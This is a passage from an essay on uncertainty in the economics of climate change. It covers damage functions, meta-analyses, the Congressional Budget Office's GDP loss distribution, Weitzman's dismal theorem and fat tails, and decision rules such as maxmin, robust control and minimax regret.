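| T² plus T⁶ | 4.5 |
| T² plus T⁷ | 4.7 |
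| T plus T² | 6.8 |
| T² alone | 9.0 |
| Zero up to a threshold, then a straight line | 11.5 |
| A straight line | 13.1 |
| Two straight lines joined at a threshold | 18.0 |

The highest figure is about sixteen times the lowest. Oddly, the formulas that rise most steeply at high temperatures give the smallest costs, probably because, when fitted to the same data, they predict less damage over the next few decades, and discounting reduces the weight given to later damage.

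With the T² formula, the cost rises from $9.0 to $14.1 if Hwang and Tol use Barrage and Nordhaus's coefficient, and to $34.7 with another coefficient from 2017. Sampling the coefficient can cover this kind of uncertainty, but not uncertainty about the shape of the damage function, because no coefficient turns a T² curve into a sloping straight line. Across all the damage functions that Hwang and Tol tried, including some fitted to other evidence, the cost ranged from $1.1 to $189.2.

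The three models in the 2010 US estimate had the same problem. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, notes that for warming of up to about 3.5°C the FUND curve lay outside PAGE's range. PAGE's simulation therefore gave very little probability to FUND's central estimate, even though the same government used both models for the same purpose. Averaging the three models took FUND's curve into account, but three equations are a small sample of those economists might have written. In *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, a University of Exeter report, more than 60 climate scientists gave their views on what existing economic models leave out, and pointed to thresholds, shocks that arrive together, and failures that set off other failures. A wider range for ψ does not add any of these to the DICE formula.

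### Putting a probability on an equation

One way to deal with structural uncertainty is to combine the results of studies that used different equations. Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, did this with 105 damage estimates from 38 studies. Their preferred formula has two switches:

D = 0.622T^1.5 + 1.775CT^1.5 + 1.997GT

D is the loss as a percentage of GDP. C is 1 if the estimate includes catastrophic damage and 0 if it does not. G is 1 if warming slows economic growth and 0 if it only lowers the level of output. A level effect reduces output only in the hot year itself, while a growth effect makes the economy expand more slowly, so the loss builds up over time.

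At 3°C, the formula gives a loss of 3.2% without growth effects or catastrophes, 9.2% with growth effects alone, 12.5% with catastrophes alone, and 18.5% with both. The evidence for both effects is fairly weak. The standard error of the catastrophe coefficient, 1.858, is larger than the coefficient. The growth coefficient depended heavily on a 2024 study by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues that *Nature* later retracted. When Howard and Sterner replaced that study with a reanalysis, growth effects at 3°C added about 3 percentage points to the loss instead of 6.

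To get a single best estimate, Howard and Sterner multiply the growth term by 60.2% and the catastrophe term by 62.1%. These are "inclusion probabilities" that Frances Moore and colleagues calculated in 2024 for growth effects and tipping points. The resulting formula gives a loss of 12.6% at 3°C of warming, or 7.1% if a narrower estimate of damage from tipping points replaces the catastrophe term.

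The 60.2% is hard to interpret. De Finetti would have accepted it as a degree of belief, and Knight would have called it an estimate. It isn't a frequency, because there is only one Earth, and warming either slows economic growth by a meaningful amount or doesn't. But leaving out growth effects gives them a weight of zero, which is no better justified.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of other studies, can also disagree. Nordhaus made this point in the published version of his Nobel lecture by showing two damage functions side by side, one he had estimated with Andrew Moffat in 2017 and one from an earlier paper by Howard and Sterner. *Between Two Worlds* (2022) observes that both came from meta-analysis, which economists had long considered an objective way to reach a consensus, but had vastly different implications for policy.

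### The Bank of England staff analysis

*Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?* (Somaiya and Holden, 2026), published last month on the Bank of England's staff blog, compares uncertainty about the climate with uncertainty about the economy. Somaiya and Holden list three reasons why nobody can be sure of future temperatures: emissions depend on choices that people have yet to make, climate models differ, and the climate varies at random. They see no consensus on even the basic relationship between warming and the economy. Warming might lower the level of output, slow its growth, cause occasional catastrophes, or some combination of these.

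Somaiya and Holden put the full range of plausible temperature paths from all the climate scenarios through Howard and Sterner's formula for level effects. With the formula fixed, differences in climate alone produced losses from zero to 7% of GDP. The alternative formulas are Howard and Sterner's growth and catastrophe versions. Somaiya and Holden conclude that the largest source of uncertainty is how climate change translates into economic damage, not how the climate itself will change.

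With Howard and Sterner's coefficients, turning on both switches at exactly 3°C of warming raises the loss from 3.2% to 18.5%. That spread of about 15 percentage points arises with no uncertainty about temperature, and it is twice as wide as the spread from every temperature path combined. The temperature range is also generous. A loss of 7% in the level formula needs about 5°C of warming, which only very high emissions would bring, and Somaiya and Holden mention that the framework for the next set of scenarios treats the highest current scenario as implausible. Without that scenario, the climate's share of the spread would be even smaller.

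The comparison probably understates uncertainty about damage, because each of the three specifications is an average of many studies' findings. Emissions scenarios come without probabilities, so the range of possible losses, from zero to 7%, does not show how likely any of them is.

### The Congressional Budget Office's distribution

In the US Congressional Budget Office paper *The Effects of Climate Change on GDP in the 21st Century*, Shirley and Swanson (2025) give a full probability distribution for how much higher or lower US GDP will be in 2100 than it would have been if temperatures had stopped changing after 2024. The average is a loss of 3.9%, and the median is a loss of 2.3%. They estimate a 79% chance of some loss, a 5% chance that GDP will be at least 21.3% lower, and a 5% chance that it will be at least 6.1% higher.

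Shirley and Swanson began with temperature. The IPCC's database had 21 suitable emissions scenarios, each already run through two simplified climate models, which gave 42 distributions of warming in 2100. They weighted the distributions equally because they did not know which were more credible. The combined distribution has an average of 3.0°C, with a 90% chance that warming will be between 1.9 and 4.2°C.

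For the effect on GDP, they collected 196 estimates from 15 studies. Only 35 of the estimates came with a margin of error, so they worked out the missing margins from similar studies. They then weighted the studies by relevance, using scores they call subjective.

| Feature of a study | Scores |
|---|---|
| Geography | US only 0.8; global 0.2 |
| Effect on output | Persistent but not permanent 0.7; permanent effect on growth 0.2; level only 0.1 |
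| Method | Econometric 0.8; other 0.2 |

Studies that share a feature split its score equally. For example, a global econometric study with persistent effects gets a share of three scores: 0.2 split among 11 studies, 0.7 among 5, and 0.8 among 9. Its shares add up to about 0.25. The scores in the table add up to 3, so the study's final weight is 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 8%.

The computer then made two million draws. For each, it picked a study at random according to these weights, picked one of the 42 temperature distributions, and drew a temperature and a GDP effect from that pair. This treats each study's weight as the probability that the study is right. The resulting distribution therefore includes the studies' disagreement about equations, which could not be captured by sampling parameters. It still leaves out equations that nobody has published.

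The tails also depend on the choice of distribution. Shirley and Swanson drew the GDP effects from a Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails get heavier as a setting called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. They set it to 3, partly because that is the lowest whole number for which the average and the variance are both finite. The loss with a 5% chance of being equalled or exceeded is then 21.3%. It would be 19.2% with a normal distribution. With the setting at 1, it would be 33.5%, and the average would not exist.

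The results hold up reasonably well when Shirley and Swanson vary their method. Under four other weighting schemes, the average loss ranges from 2.8% to 5.1%, and the 5% figure from 17.0% to 23.0%. Dropping only the Kotz study lowers the average to 3.0% and the 5% figure to 17.4%.

The choice between other economists' damage functions makes far more difference. Shirley and Swanson combined their temperature distribution with the two damage functions from Nordhaus's Nobel lecture, which cover world output, not just US output. They found a 5% chance of losing at least 2.6% of output with Nordhaus and Moffat's function, and at least 27.2% with Howard and Sterner's. A finance ministry that asked for the 1-in-20 loss could therefore get answers that differ tenfold from competent economists using the same temperature distribution.

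### Why one chance in twenty is not one year in twenty

Nearly all the spread in the Congressional Budget Office's distribution of losses in 2100 comes from lack of knowledge. The temperature distributions reflect doubt about emissions and about how the climate responds to them, and the margins of error around the GDP estimates reflect doubt about the average effect of warming. The weather in 2100 contributes very little. A 5% chance of a 21% loss in that year therefore does not mean that such a bad year would come about once in two decades.

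If the 5% came entirely from chance variation, with each year independent of the last, there would be a 64% chance of at least one such loss in any twenty years. If it came entirely from lack of knowledge, there would be a 5% chance that all twenty years were that bad and a 95% chance that none was. The distribution for 2100 alone would be identical in these two extreme cases, but a government would prepare for them differently. It would use reserves or insurance to cover occasional bad years, and would plan lower spending for a permanently smaller economy.

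A 21.3% loss in 2100 could result from slightly slower growth, without a single bad year. If the US economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would be about 4.4 times its 2025 size by 2100. Slowing that growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year would leave it at about 3.5 times its 2025 size, or 21% smaller than it would otherwise have been. The same distribution is also consistent with a history full of crashes and recoveries, because it describes only where the economy ends up relative to a path without further warming.

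Somaiya and Holden explain why many projections leave out yearly variation. Random local swings in temperature average out across the world, so they hardly affect long-term projections of global temperature. They matter much more over short periods and small areas. A country's farmers and treasury have to deal with local heat and rain, so these swings may still have a large effect on the national budget.

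### Arbitrary forms and honest guesses

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks all this effort gives a false impression of knowledge. In a 2013 paper that Frank quotes, he argued that modellers can "obtain almost any desired result because key inputs can be chosen arbitrarily". Damage functions are his clearest example. According to Frank, economists chose quadratic and exponential forms mainly because damage ought to rise faster than temperature and such formulas are easy to work with, and nobody has offered a deeper scientific reason for their shape.

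"Arbitrary" is a little too strong for the best recent work. Howard and Sterner chose an exponent of 1.5 by testing alternatives in steps of 0.1 and comparing their fit to the data, with a penalty for complexity. But this method can only choose between formulas where there are estimates to fit. Even at 3°C, the result depends on whether to include growth effects and catastrophes. Pindyck's complaint is strongest at high temperatures, where a simulation can make an invented range look like a finding.

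Frank argues that when the evidence does not determine the damage function, choosing one partly involves judging which mistakes would be worse. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk. Frank draws on the philosopher Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that a scientist should demand stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. A damage function that is too low could lead to dangerous warming, and one that is too high could lead to wasted spending on cutting emissions. Frank thinks the first error is much worse, so he argues that if the evidence permits both a cautious function and an optimistic one, an economist advising a government may have a duty to use the cautious one. For him, that means including the small chance of catastrophe.

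In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and let the people in charge supply the values. Frank answers that value judgements enter earlier, when someone picks the prior distribution or decides which uncertainties to include. The Congressional Budget Office's scores are an example. Its 5% figure is the kind of probability Jeffrey wanted, but it would have been different if Shirley and Swanson had considered global studies as relevant as American ones.

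Frank is right that advisers cannot avoid such choices, but it is less clear that they should lean towards caution in making them. A minister who does not know that an estimate already includes a safety margin may add another. Frank thinks the weakest part of his argument is that it treats models as either acceptable or unacceptable on the evidence, when some acceptable models have better support than others.

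Pindyck concluded that governments would do better without these models. Their defenders reply that a government that refuses to estimate damage still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and its decision implies a guess that nobody can inspect. Frank similarly argues for keeping the models as one of several aids to decisions, because they make the choices explicit. Rising and colleagues think that current estimates omit some of the biggest risks, but they also see value in models as a way to bring together opposing views and different disciplines.

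This is a good argument for building models and publishing their assumptions. Anyone who thinks that US studies deserve a score of 0.5 instead of 0.8 can change the number and recalculate the result, which they could not do with a minister's hunch. It is a weaker argument for quoting the result alone, because a legislator who sees only "a 5 percent chance" of losing a fifth of GDP cannot tell that the figure depends on a table of subjective scores. Weitzman suggested that economists might help most by saying openly that their estimates could be wildly inaccurate, depending on what they had assumed about damage at high temperatures.

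## When extreme outcomes dominate the average

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) gave a mathematical reason why damage estimates could be far wrong. He argued that when people know little about how bad warming could get, an average can depend almost entirely on outcomes far outside anyone's experience. In the limiting case, the average has no finite value. He called this the dismal theorem. The result depends on how fast disasters become less likely as they get worse, compared with how fast the harm they do increases.

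### Thin tails and fat tails

The tail of a distribution covers extreme outcomes. A tail is thin if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls exponentially or faster as the threshold rises, and fat if it falls more slowly. Economists define these categories slightly differently. Conte and Kelly (2021) put the lognormal distribution in a separate "heavy-tailed" class, while Weitzman counts it as fat-tailed.

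*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century, both chosen to give about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail (exponential) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 15°C | 0.055% | 2.5% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

With the thin tail, each further degree removes 39% of the remaining probability, however high the temperature is. With the fat tail, going from 10 to 11°C removes only 11%, and going from 20 to 21°C only 6%. The two distributions almost agree at 4.5°C, but at 20°C the fat-tailed probability is about 380 times the thin-tailed one. Neither is a forecast, and Pindyck knew of no data that could show which shape is right.

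The average of a fat-tailed distribution may not exist. The Pareto distribution in the table has an average of 3°C but no finite variance. If its exponent were ½ instead of 4/3, it would have no finite average either. If a modeller then drew warming values from it at random, their average would never converge, because every so often a new draw would be large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones.

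### How doubt fattens a tail

Uncertainty about which thin tail is right can be enough to produce a fat tail. Suppose two climate scientists agree on the chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C but disagree about how quickly the probability of higher values shrinks. One thinks it falls to a fifth with every further degree, and the other thinks it falls to a fifth every three degrees. Six degrees above 4.5°C, the optimist has 1/15,625 of the original probability left and the pessimist has 1/25. A planner who trusts them equally takes the average, about 1/50, nearly all of which comes from the pessimist's estimate. Averaging the two distances instead, so that the probability falls to a fifth every two degrees, would give 1/125, which is about 2.5 times too low. Twelve degrees above 4.5°C, the same shortcut gives a figure 12.5 times too low.

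Weitzman (2012), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, made a similar calculation using the opinions of 14 climate scientists interviewed by Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues. The increase in climate sensitivity over which a scientist's tail probability fell to a fifth ranged from 0.6 to 4°C. Weitzman assumed that every scientist's distribution had a thin tail, but treated its rate of decline as uncertain. If climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C, a typical rate implies a 0.25% chance that it is above 10°C and a 0.03% chance that it is above 12°C. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate raises these chances to 1.7% and 0.66%. He admitted that the example was a stretch, since it extends each scientist's answers well beyond the range they were asked about.

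As in other simulations, assigning probabilities to the possible answers turns lack of knowledge into risk. Here it also gives the combined distribution a much fatter tail than a typical scientist's distribution has.

### The dismal theorem

The model in Weitzman's 2009 article has two dates, the present and a time roughly two centuries ahead. Consumption today is set to 1, and C is future consumption after subtracting all climate damage. Growth between the two dates is y = ln C, so y = 0 means no change and y = −2.3 means a 90% fall in consumption.

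Weitzman assumes constant relative risk aversion, which is standard in economics. Under this assumption, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where C is consumption and η (eta) measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen by 99%.

He then asks how much people would give up today for one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in the future. The answer is

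E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here β accounts for impatience, f(y) is the probability density of growth, and e^(−ηy) is C^(−η) written in terms of y. The integral covers every possible value of y. Weitzman uses E[M] to measure how much uncertainty about the future matters today.

Suppose growth follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known spread s. The integral is then finite:

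E[M] = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

With η at 2, the part that depends on the spread is e^(2s²), which is about 7 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3. If a planner is almost sure that s is 1 but sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is 3, the likely case contributes about 7 to the average and the remote case contributes about 66, roughly nine times as much.

Nobody knows the true spread, so people have to estimate it from limited evidence. Weitzman represents the evidence as n observations of growth. Before seeing them, the planner gives each possible spread a weight of s^(−k), where a larger k means stronger prior grounds for ruling out large spreads. Combining the two by Bayes' rule turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, the heavier-tailed bell curve that the Congressional Budget Office also used. Far out on the side of large losses, its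 density shrinks in proportion to 1/|y|^(n+k). The expression inside the integral then behaves like

e^(η|y|) / |y|^(n+k)

The numerator makes the integral diverge. It reflects the rising value of consumption to people who have almost none. It grows exponentially with |y|, while the probability shrinks only as a power of |y|, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. If η is 2 and n + k is 50, the expression falls until |y| reaches 25 and then rises forever, so the area under it is infinite. More data would move the turning point further out, but no finite amount of data would remove it.

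The result holds for a wide range of starting distributions besides the bell curve. Weitzman showed that an unknown spread produces the same kind of tail even from some distributions that would have a definite worst case if the spread were known. The result also holds when relative risk aversion varies with consumption, as long as it stays above some positive level as consumption falls towards zero.

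Weitzman thought this bore on the dispute over Savage's axioms. If ordinary expected utility already makes people much more averse to an unknown spread than to a known one, economists may not need to add a separate dislike of ambiguity. But the argument stays within Savage's framework, because the planner begins with a weight for every possible spread. A follower of Knight could object that these weights have no better foundation than the probabilities in any other damage model. Weitzman conceded that weights that fall faster than any power of s would make the answer finite, though its size would depend on the weights chosen.

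### Nobody would pay everything

Taken literally, an infinite E[M] means that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce emissions even slightly. Weitzman did not recommend that. The absurd result comes from including levels of consumption at which nobody would be alive. If the world consumes about $100 trillion a year today, then at |y| = 25, where the expression above starts to rise, the whole world would consume about $1,400 a year.

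Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used a hypothetical asteroid to challenge the assumption about utility. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero. People with constant relative risk aversion above 1 would pay this however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. Nordhaus pointed out that other utility functions also reflect risk aversion but do not fall to minus infinity at zero consumption, and that the theorem does not hold for these functions.

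Pindyck's remedy is to limit the value of an extra unit of consumption. He agrees that this value should become very large as people approach starvation, but not infinite. In his simplified model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of what it would have been, so 9°C of warming reduces it by 90%. The table uses his formulas, with η at 2, to show the expected value of an extra unit of consumption under each of the two distributions for warming, if that value stops rising at a chosen level of loss. In a world without warming, the value is 1.

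| Loss at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 95% | 13.0 | 20.1 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

Any limit below 100% gives a finite answer. With a limit of 80% or 90%, the thin-tailed distribution gives a slightly stronger case for cutting emissions than the fat-tailed one, because it puts more probability on moderately high temperatures. Pindyck concluded that economists should consider the whole distribution, not only whether its tail is fat. He added that climate change is not the only possible catastrophe. If there were twelve, and people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each one on its own, they could not pay 120% to avoid them all.

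### Is the real tail that fat?

Nordhaus also looked for evidence about the tail. He examined how output per person changed in 188 countries over every ten-year period from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods and by more than half in about 1%. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the worst declines.

Among these disasters, collapses were about 19 times rarer when the share of output that survived was half as large. With η at 2, the same halving makes an extra dollar only four times as valuable, so the probability falls fast enough to keep the average finite. Nordhaus concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

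His evidence is weaker for the worst cases. Among declines of more than 70%, each halving made a collapse only about five times rarer. If the true exponent were one standard error lower than his estimate, the factor would be about three, and the average would not be finite. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A national collapse is also an imperfect guide to a global one, since Liberia could still receive aid and goods from countries that had not collapsed.

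Nordhaus also tried to set an upper limit on temperature. Ice from Vostok in Antarctica provides a record of carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. A simple comparison of the two overstates climate sensitivity, because carbon dioxide warms the planet but warming also releases carbon dioxide. Nordhaus treated the overstated figure as a ceiling and suggested ruling out sensitivities above about 12°C. That is far above the likely range, but any ceiling removes the infinity if damage at that temperature is also limited.

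His objection about policy is harder to answer with data. The theorem describes how bad the future might be, but it doesn't include policy. If cutting emissions would not prevent the very worst outcomes, they would be just as bad with the policy as without it, and so would not affect the comparison.

### Every limit is a guess

Weitzman had already replied to an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepted that real societies would not pay everything they had, and that economists could easily remove the infinity by changing the utility function, cutting off the distribution or setting a minimum level of consumption. But the result would then depend heavily on how they did it, and they have little evidence to guide them. In Pindyck's model with the fat tail, for example, moving the limit from a 90% loss to a 99.9% loss raises the answer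 from about 12 to about 298, and no economist has data on which limit is right.

Weitzman's 2009 article includes a floor on consumption, which he derived from the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate that value from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying is treating their life as worth $10 million. Typical estimates are about 100 times a person's annual consumption, which in Weitzman's model implies a floor at about 1% of today's consumption. The value of civilisation as a whole is presumably higher. If it is 1,000 times annual consumption, the floor drops to about 0.1%.

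The result depends heavily on the value chosen. Weitzman assumed an η of 2 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. He calculated that people would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the danger if the value is 1,000. With the same probability of catastrophe, the formula gives about 33% if the value is 100.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a cap resolves the problem. It also answers Nordhaus's ceiling on climate sensitivity, because a limit on temperature does not determine how much damage that temperature would do. It is less effective against Pindyck's point that a strong climate policy can be justified without a fat tail. If there is a real chance of warming that everyone agrees would be catastrophic, and people can do something about it, they have a reason to act whatever the shape of the distribution beyond that point.

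Nordhaus had also argued that governments could learn how sensitive the climate is and adjust their policies. Weitzman doubted that they would learn in time. By his rough figures, about 35% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after a century and about 20% after a thousand years, so a government that saw disaster coming could not quickly reverse the buildup.

In practice, Weitzman and Nordhaus were closer than their argument suggests. In a symposium with Nordhaus and Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technicalities. He wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis, but to try many assumptions about extremes and admit when the answer changed. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when such analysis should apply.

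### Fat tails in the PAGE model

Weitzman's model is too abstract to show how much fat tails would change an ordinary damage estimate. In *High impact, low probability*, Dietz (2009) tested this by running the PAGE model 1,000 times for the years 2000 to 2200 under high emissions. He compared the distributions for two inputs from the British government's 2006 Stern Review with fatter-tailed ones.

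One input was climate sensitivity, for which the Stern Review's range stopped at 4.5°C. Dietz used a distribution fitted to a very large set of climate model runs, with a best estimate of 3.2°C and a 1% chance of a value above 8.2°C. The other input was the exponent in the damage function, which determines how steeply losses rise with temperature. The Stern Review used values from 1 to 3, with 1.3 the most likely. Dietz raised the most likely value to 1.7 and allowed a 1% chance of a value above 3.8.

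Global losses never reached 90% of consumption with the original distributions. With the new ones, they did in 5.5% of runs, and in 5.0% the formula gave losses of 100% or more. Keeping greenhouse gases near 550 parts per million reduced that 5.0% to 0.5%. Some regions fared worse than the world as a whole. Under high emissions, the chance that at least one region would lose everything rose from 2.3% with the original distributions to 12.9% with the new ones.

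Dietz changed both inputs together, so his runs do not show how much each contributed. The combination has such a large effect because his damage formula makes the loss proportional to (T/2.5) raised to the exponent. PAGE's best estimate of the loss at 2.5°C was about 1.3% of GDP.

| Warming | Exponent 1.3 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 5°C | 3.2% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
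| 10°C | 7.9% | 20.8% | 83.2% |

With an exponent of 1.3, a 2% chance of 10°C adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the expected loss. With an exponent of 3, it adds about 1.7 points, more than the entire loss at 2.5°C. So a fat tail for temperature has little effect on the average if the damage function is nearly straight, and a large effect if it is steep. There is less evidence for the exponent than for climate sensitivity. Dietz fitted his distribution for climate sensitivity to thousands of climate simulations, but had to choose his distribution for the exponent largely by assumption.

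The runs also support Weitzman's point about caps. Dietz had to cap losses because the formula could otherwise produce losses larger than the whole economy. With the Stern Review's low discount rate and an η of 1, raising the cap from 75% to 99% of consumption increased the overall cost of climate change from 11.8% to 15.3% of present income per person. Raising it to 99.99999% increased the cost to 18.6%.

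Dietz found that discounting mattered a great deal, although Weitzman had suggested it might matter less than the tail. With the maximum loss at 99%, raising the rate at which the model discounts future welfare from 0.1% to 3% a year cut the cost from 15.3% to 2.8%. Most of the catastrophes in his runs happened after 2150, so the higher rate gave even near-total losses little weight.

The social cost of carbon shows most clearly how a few runs can dominate an average. With greenhouse gases near 550 parts per million, and with both η and the discount rate for welfare at 3, the average cost was $55 a tonne, but 95% of the runs gave $34 or less. The highest 5% accounted for more than two-fifths of the average. A government that used the $55 figure would be relying heavily on about fifty runs, which depend on the least certain parts of the model.

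Rarity is a poor reason to leave out extreme outcomes. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to the tail. He notes that the IPCC calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is below 5%, and that most of the dangers people insure against, such as a car crash in any given year, also fall below that threshold.

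### Two centuries and a single year

The dismal theorem, like the Congressional Budget Office's distribution for 2100, concerns where the economy ends up, in this case about two hundred years from now. It does not address how often bad years occur before then. Losses in individual years can also have fat tails, but researchers have to establish that separately, from records of storms and other disasters.

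An exceedance probability is finite even when the average is infinite. In Pindyck's fat-tailed example, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite, but the chance of at least 10°C of warming is 4.1%. The thin-tailed distribution gives a chance of 0.67% for the same threshold, although the two distributions are almost indistinguishable at 4.5°C. Anyone who reports the chance of an extreme loss still has to choose between tails like these, usually with very little data from the range where they differ.

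## Decision rules that do not need one agreed probability

A government that cannot tell which estimate of the tail is right must still decide how fast to cut emissions. Heal and Millner argued that it need not treat a merged distribution as if it were well founded. Economists have tried four alternatives in climate models: maxmin expected utility, smooth ambiguity aversion, robust control and minimax regret. All four require someone to choose inputs, which can matter as much as the choice of a probability.

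### Two policies and two possible worlds

Suppose a government has to choose between strong and weak abatement (cuts in emissions) before it knows whether climate damages will be mild or severe. The table gives the total cost of each policy, including the damage it fails to prevent, in invented units.

| Policy | Cost if damages are mild | Cost if damages are severe | Expected cost with a 10% chance of severe damages |
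|---|---|---|---|
| Strong abatement | 3 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Weak abatement | 2 | 14 | 3.2 |

If p is the chance of severe damages, strong abatement costs 3 + 3p on average and weak abatement costs 2 + 12p. The two are equal when p is 1/9, or about 11.1%. Weak abatement is slightly cheaper on average if p is 10%, but strong abatement is cheaper if p is 12%. Advisers who hold these two estimates will therefore recommend opposite policies, and the evidence about severe warming is not good enough to choose between the estimates.

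### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out this rule in 1989. The government lists the probability distributions it considers plausible, works out the expected utility of each policy under every one of them, and judges each policy by its lowest result:

V(a) = min E_π[u(a)], over every π in Π

Here a is a policy, u is the value of its outcome, π is one distribution and Π is the set of distributions. The government picks the policy with the highest V. It has to specify Π but does not have to weight the distributions in it.

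If the government thinks the chance of severe damages is between 5% and 20%, strong abatement has an expected cost of at most 3.6 and weak abatement of at most 4.4, so strong abatement is the better choice under this rule. Only the top of the range matters, because both policies cost more when damages are severe. A range of 1% to 12% would give the same answer, although nearly all of it lies below the break-even point. A government that rules out no probability compares the worst outcome of each policy, which costs 6 under strong abatement and 14 under weak abatement. Decision theorists call this extreme version maximin.

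### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a less drastic rule in 2005. The government gives each model m a weight p, and then applies a curve φ (phi) to the expected utility under each model before averaging:

V(a) = p₁φ(EU₁(a)) + p₂φ(EU₂(a)) + …

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as utility rises, a loss under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another. The government has to supply the models, their weights and φ.

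Suppose one model puts the chance of severe damages at 2%, another puts it at 18%, and the government gives them equal weight. Strong abatement then costs 3.06 on average under the optimistic model and 3.54 under the pessimistic one, while weak abatement costs 2.24 and 4.16. The overall averages are still 3.3 and 3.2, but the cost of weak abatement differs more between the models. A common family of curves raises each model's average cost to the power 1 + α before averaging across models, where α measures ambiguity aversion. With α at 1, the squared costs average 10.9 for strong abatement and 11.2 for weak, so strong abatement is slightly better by this measure.

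The curve in effect moves weight towards the models in which a policy does badly. For a government considering a small change from weak abatement, the pessimistic model would count for 65% instead of 50%. As α rises without limit, only the worst model counts. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, therefore treat maxmin as the limiting case of the smooth rule.

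### Robust control

Engineers developed robust control for machines that have to work even when the equations describing them are slightly wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics. The planner starts from a baseline distribution p and imagines an opponent who changes the probabilities to make the planner's policy look as bad as possible. The opponent pays a penalty for moving away from the baseline:

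V(a) = min { E_q[u(a)] + κR(q, p) }, over every distribution q

R is the relative entropy, the sum of q × log(q/p) over all outcomes. It is zero when q and p are the same and grows as they diverge. The penalty rate κ (kappa) reflects how much the planner trusts the baseline. With a very high κ, the rule is close to expected utility, and lowering κ moves it towards the worst case.

With a baseline chance of severe damages of 10% and a κ of 10, the opponent responds to weak abatement by raising that chance to 27%, which makes the expected cost 5.2. Subtracting the penalty of 1.1 leaves 4.1. Under strong abatement, the opponent gains less by raising the chance and raises it only to 13%. The cost after subtracting the penalty is then 3.3, so the planner prefers strong abatement.

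The rule addresses the last of Berger and Marinacci's three layers of doubt, which is whether the right model is among those available. The opponent can choose distributions that nobody has written down, as long as they give no probability to outcomes the baseline rules out.

### Minimax regret

Savage, whose axioms support expected utility, described this rule in 1951. Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves in a given state of the world and what the best available policy would have achieved there. The government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

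min over a of max over s of [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(a, s) ]

Here w is welfare, s is a possible state of the world, and d stands for each available policy in turn. The government lists the states and policies but supplies no probabilities.

If damages are mild, a government that chose strong abatement has spent 1 more than it needed to. If they are severe, a government that chose weak abatement has lost 8 that it could have saved. The largest regret is 1 for strong abatement and 8 for weak abatement, so a rule that minimizes the largest regret favors strong abatement.

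Minimax regret and maximin can lead to different choices. Suppose strong abatement cost 13 whether damages were mild or severe. Its worst outcome, 13, would still be better than the 14 for weak abatement, so maximin would select it. But strong abatement would cost 11 more than weak abatement if damages were mild and only 1 less if they were severe, so minimax regret would select weak abatement.

In the original example, every rule can produce either answer.

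| Rule | What the government supplies | Result for strong | Result for weak | When weak abatement wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | A probability of 10% | 3.30 | 3.20 | Probability below 11.1% |
| Maxmin | A range of 5% to 20% | 3.60 | 4.40 | Top of the range below 11.1% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Models at 2% and 18%, equal weights, α = 1 | 3.31 | 3.34 | α below about 0.75 |
| Robust control | A baseline of 10%, κ = 10 | 3.34 | 4.09 | κ above about 64 |
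| Minimax regret | Lists of worlds and policies | 1 | 8 | No severe world on the list |

### Ambiguity aversion in the DICE model

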